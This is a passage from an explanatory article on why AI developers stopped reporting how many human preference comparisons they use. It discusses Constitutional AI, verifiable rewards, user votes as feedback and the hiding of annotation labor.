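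A developer can give a rough figure without revealing much. Inflection AI, which commissions some of its own datasets, estimates in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* that it may use "thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples" from each dataset. A range that wide would be of little use to a competitor, but it is more than OpenAI has offered.

### A change of focus, or nothing new to report

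Chalkidis accepts that companies may be protecting a competitive edge, but he thinks the silence has more to do with three other factors:

- Developers now concentrate on reasoning, images, speech and agents, so their documents cover alignment mainly through tests and red-teaming.
- There may be nothing fundamentally new to report about human feedback, because companies use similar methods with some differences, such as larger datasets and new algorithms.
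- AI feedback and automatic checks have taken over much of the work.

Recent system cards, the long documents that now accompany many new models, support the first point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. About 40 are on capabilities, and nearly 50 are on the assessment of the model's alignment. The description of the training data and process takes up one page, and the section on crowdworkers has two sentences.

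A total would take up only one line, so lack of space probably doesn't explain why developers leave it out. The type of document doesn't predict well whether they include one, either. Meta's only total for Llama 3's human annotations appeared in the short model card rather than the long research paper. The timing also counts against reasoning models as an explanation, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's figures more than a year before it released its first reasoning model.

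The second factor could explain why developers no longer describe their annotation procedures at length, since readers can find similar ones in the older papers. It explains the missing counts less well, because the size of the datasets changed, and Chalkidis himself lists larger datasets among the differences. Developers also don't usually require a result to be novel before they report it, since they publish scores on the same benchmarks for one model after another.

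### Judgments by models

The third factor begins with Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in December 2022 to train a harmless assistant without human judgments of harmfulness. People write a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model applies them in two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.
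2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. Another model reads both answers together with a principle and estimates which answer fits the principle better. Its estimates take the place of human choices in training the preference model.

The judging model's estimates can reflect uncertainty. If it estimates an 80% chance that answer A is better, the preference model is trained to predict 80%, whereas a single human choice would count as 100%.

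Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness in the Constitutional AI paper. The preference model trained on 135,296 of them, about 43% of the total, and on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The human portion was slightly larger than the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF. AI feedback had replaced the red-teaming comparisons, which made up about a quarter of that earlier dataset. Using both sources did not prevent Anthropic from reporting a count for each.

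Developers that no longer need human judgments also have little reason to hide it, because reporting a low number, or zero, can make a company look efficient and spare it questions about working conditions. Wan and colleagues recall that several companies volunteered, for the 2024 edition of the transparency index, that they used no human labor to create their training data.

Meta's statement that most of Llama 3's training data was model-generated doesn't show that models had replaced annotators either, because it describes who wrote the text, not who judged it. AI feedback has probably made the number of human judgments seem less important to developers, but that doesn't explain why they would keep the number secret.

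### Rewards from automatic checks

Verifiable rewards remove the need for a judge in subjects where a program can check the model's answers, such as mathematics and coding. People then contribute mainly by writing problems and tests. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert writes that, apart from preferences, developers now use human data mainly for prompts and for difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do.

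The method became prominent with the reasoning models that OpenAI and DeepSeek released in late 2024 and early 2025, too late to explain the lack of a figure for GPT-4 in 2023 or of a total for Llama 3 in July 2024. It is a better explanation for some later models. The French company Mistral limited this phase of training for its reasoning model Magistral to problems with verifiable solutions, according to Chalkidis, so there may have been no comparisons to count.

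Automatic checks work poorly for advice, fiction or tone, where there is no correct answer, so developers of general assistants still need another way to judge those responses. In a passage that Chalkidis quotes, Alibaba's Qwen team says preference training is meant to improve "helpfulness, engagement, and style".

### Has the count lost its meaning?

A developer publishing a single number today would have to decide which feedback to count. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, and OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* groups human feedback from trainers, red-teamers, employees and users together. A user's click and a trained annotator's judgment may each count as one comparison, but they may not be equally informative.

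Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a formula that shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that a share p of people would prefer response A to response B. The probability that a given user picks A is

P(A) = 1/2 + η · (p − 1/2)

where η measures how attentive the user is. At η = 0 the user clicks at random, and at η = 1 the user chooses A with probability p, like a careful annotator. If 70% of people prefer A, a user with η = 0.5 picks it 60% of the time. The signal is half as strong, so it takes about four times as many votes to distinguish it from chance. A million votes from such users would be worth roughly 250,000 careful judgments.

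Users' attentiveness is hard to measure because a company can't choose what they ask. Cai and Li propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's response more often, while careless users choose each about equally. The company can then discard votes from users who seem careless. An advantage of user votes is that users know better than any annotator what they wanted from their question.

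Some preference pairs involve no human judgment. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. A developer can generate one poem with the letter rule and another without it, then label the first as preferred. Scoring rubrics also make human input hard to count. If an expert writes a list of criteria and a model uses it to grade 1,000 responses, the developer could reasonably count one human contribution or 1,000 judgments.

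There are good reasons to be cautious about giving a single total, but they don't justify withholding every number. Anthropic had already shown in 2022 that a developer can report human and AI comparisons separately. Meta must have had a total for Llama 3 in a single unit to calculate that 82.0% of its comparisons were general English.

### "Labor obfuscation"

Chalkidis argues that companies hide the human labor essential to their models, which makes its contribution look small. He calls this "labor obfuscation", a term from earlier work, and compares it to the way people overlook the workers who produce their food and clothes. Since 2023, journalists have described how companies outsource annotation around the world, mainly to poorer countries, while developers stopped explaining how they hire and train annotators.

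His contrast with the early projects is too sharp. He describes their annotators as mostly based in the United States, but in his own summary he mentions a project whose annotators lived mostly in Southeast Asia and the United States. Outsourcing to poorer countries was therefore not new in 2023, but the amount developers disclosed about it had changed.

Criticism of working conditions gives companies a reason to hide pay, locations and vendors, but a weaker reason to hide the number of comparisons. Llama 2 fits this explanation, because Meta published the count but left out wages, countries and vendor names. Anthropic, by contrast, gives no count in its 2026 system card, but it acknowledges that crowdworkers help improve its models and promises to use only platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces. It could have left that section out if it wanted to conceal that people do this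 work.

Chalkidis could still be right about the effect, whatever the motive. A count lets outsiders estimate how much work went into a model. If each comparison took two minutes, which is probably too low, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons took about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work for one person. Outsiders can't make even this rough estimate for the models that followed. Anthropic's two sentences also leave out how many people it employs this way, where they live and what they earn.

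Developers' contracts with annotation vendors are an even weaker explanation for the missing counts. Lambert notes that the default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data. This may be one reason why, by his account, no open model released by 2026 came with fully open human preference data and a description of how the developer collected it. But a company that can't release the comparisons may still be able to state how many it bought. Meta used several vendors for Llama 2 and published the size of every batch.

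### Developers still collect human preferences

Documents from 2025 and 2026 show that at least some developers kept collecting human preference data after they stopped publishing figures.

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which writes in its system card of September 1, 2026 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic may use some of the selections to compare finished models rather than train new ones, but it presents all three tasks as ways to improve its models. In an undated notice about model training, it lists human ratings alongside Constitutional AI, so it evidently treats the two as complements.

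OpenAI's statements are less specific. OpenAI states in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the transparency index, that its 2025 reasoning models o3 and o4-mini trained partly on information from users, "human trainers and researchers". The index gave this answer 0 points for describing how OpenAI acquires data. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a collection of voluntary reports by AI companies, OpenAI says it aligns its models "to human preferences" during post-training. It could do that with new comparisons, old ones or a model trained to imitate people's choices. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra confirms only that OpenAI and its vendors were still creating some kind of training data in 2026.

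Outside researchers also describe collection as an ongoing business. Cai and Li write that major developers employ full-time teams to label preference data. Wan and colleagues cite the entry of companies such as Turing and Mercor into the human data market and Meta's major deal for Scale AI, which supplied annotators for OpenAI's first text experiments in 2019. These businesses also sell other kinds of human work, so their growth doesn't show how many comparisons developers buy. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A developer could be collecting far fewer human comparisons than Meta did in 2023, or more of them even while relying mostly on AI feedback.
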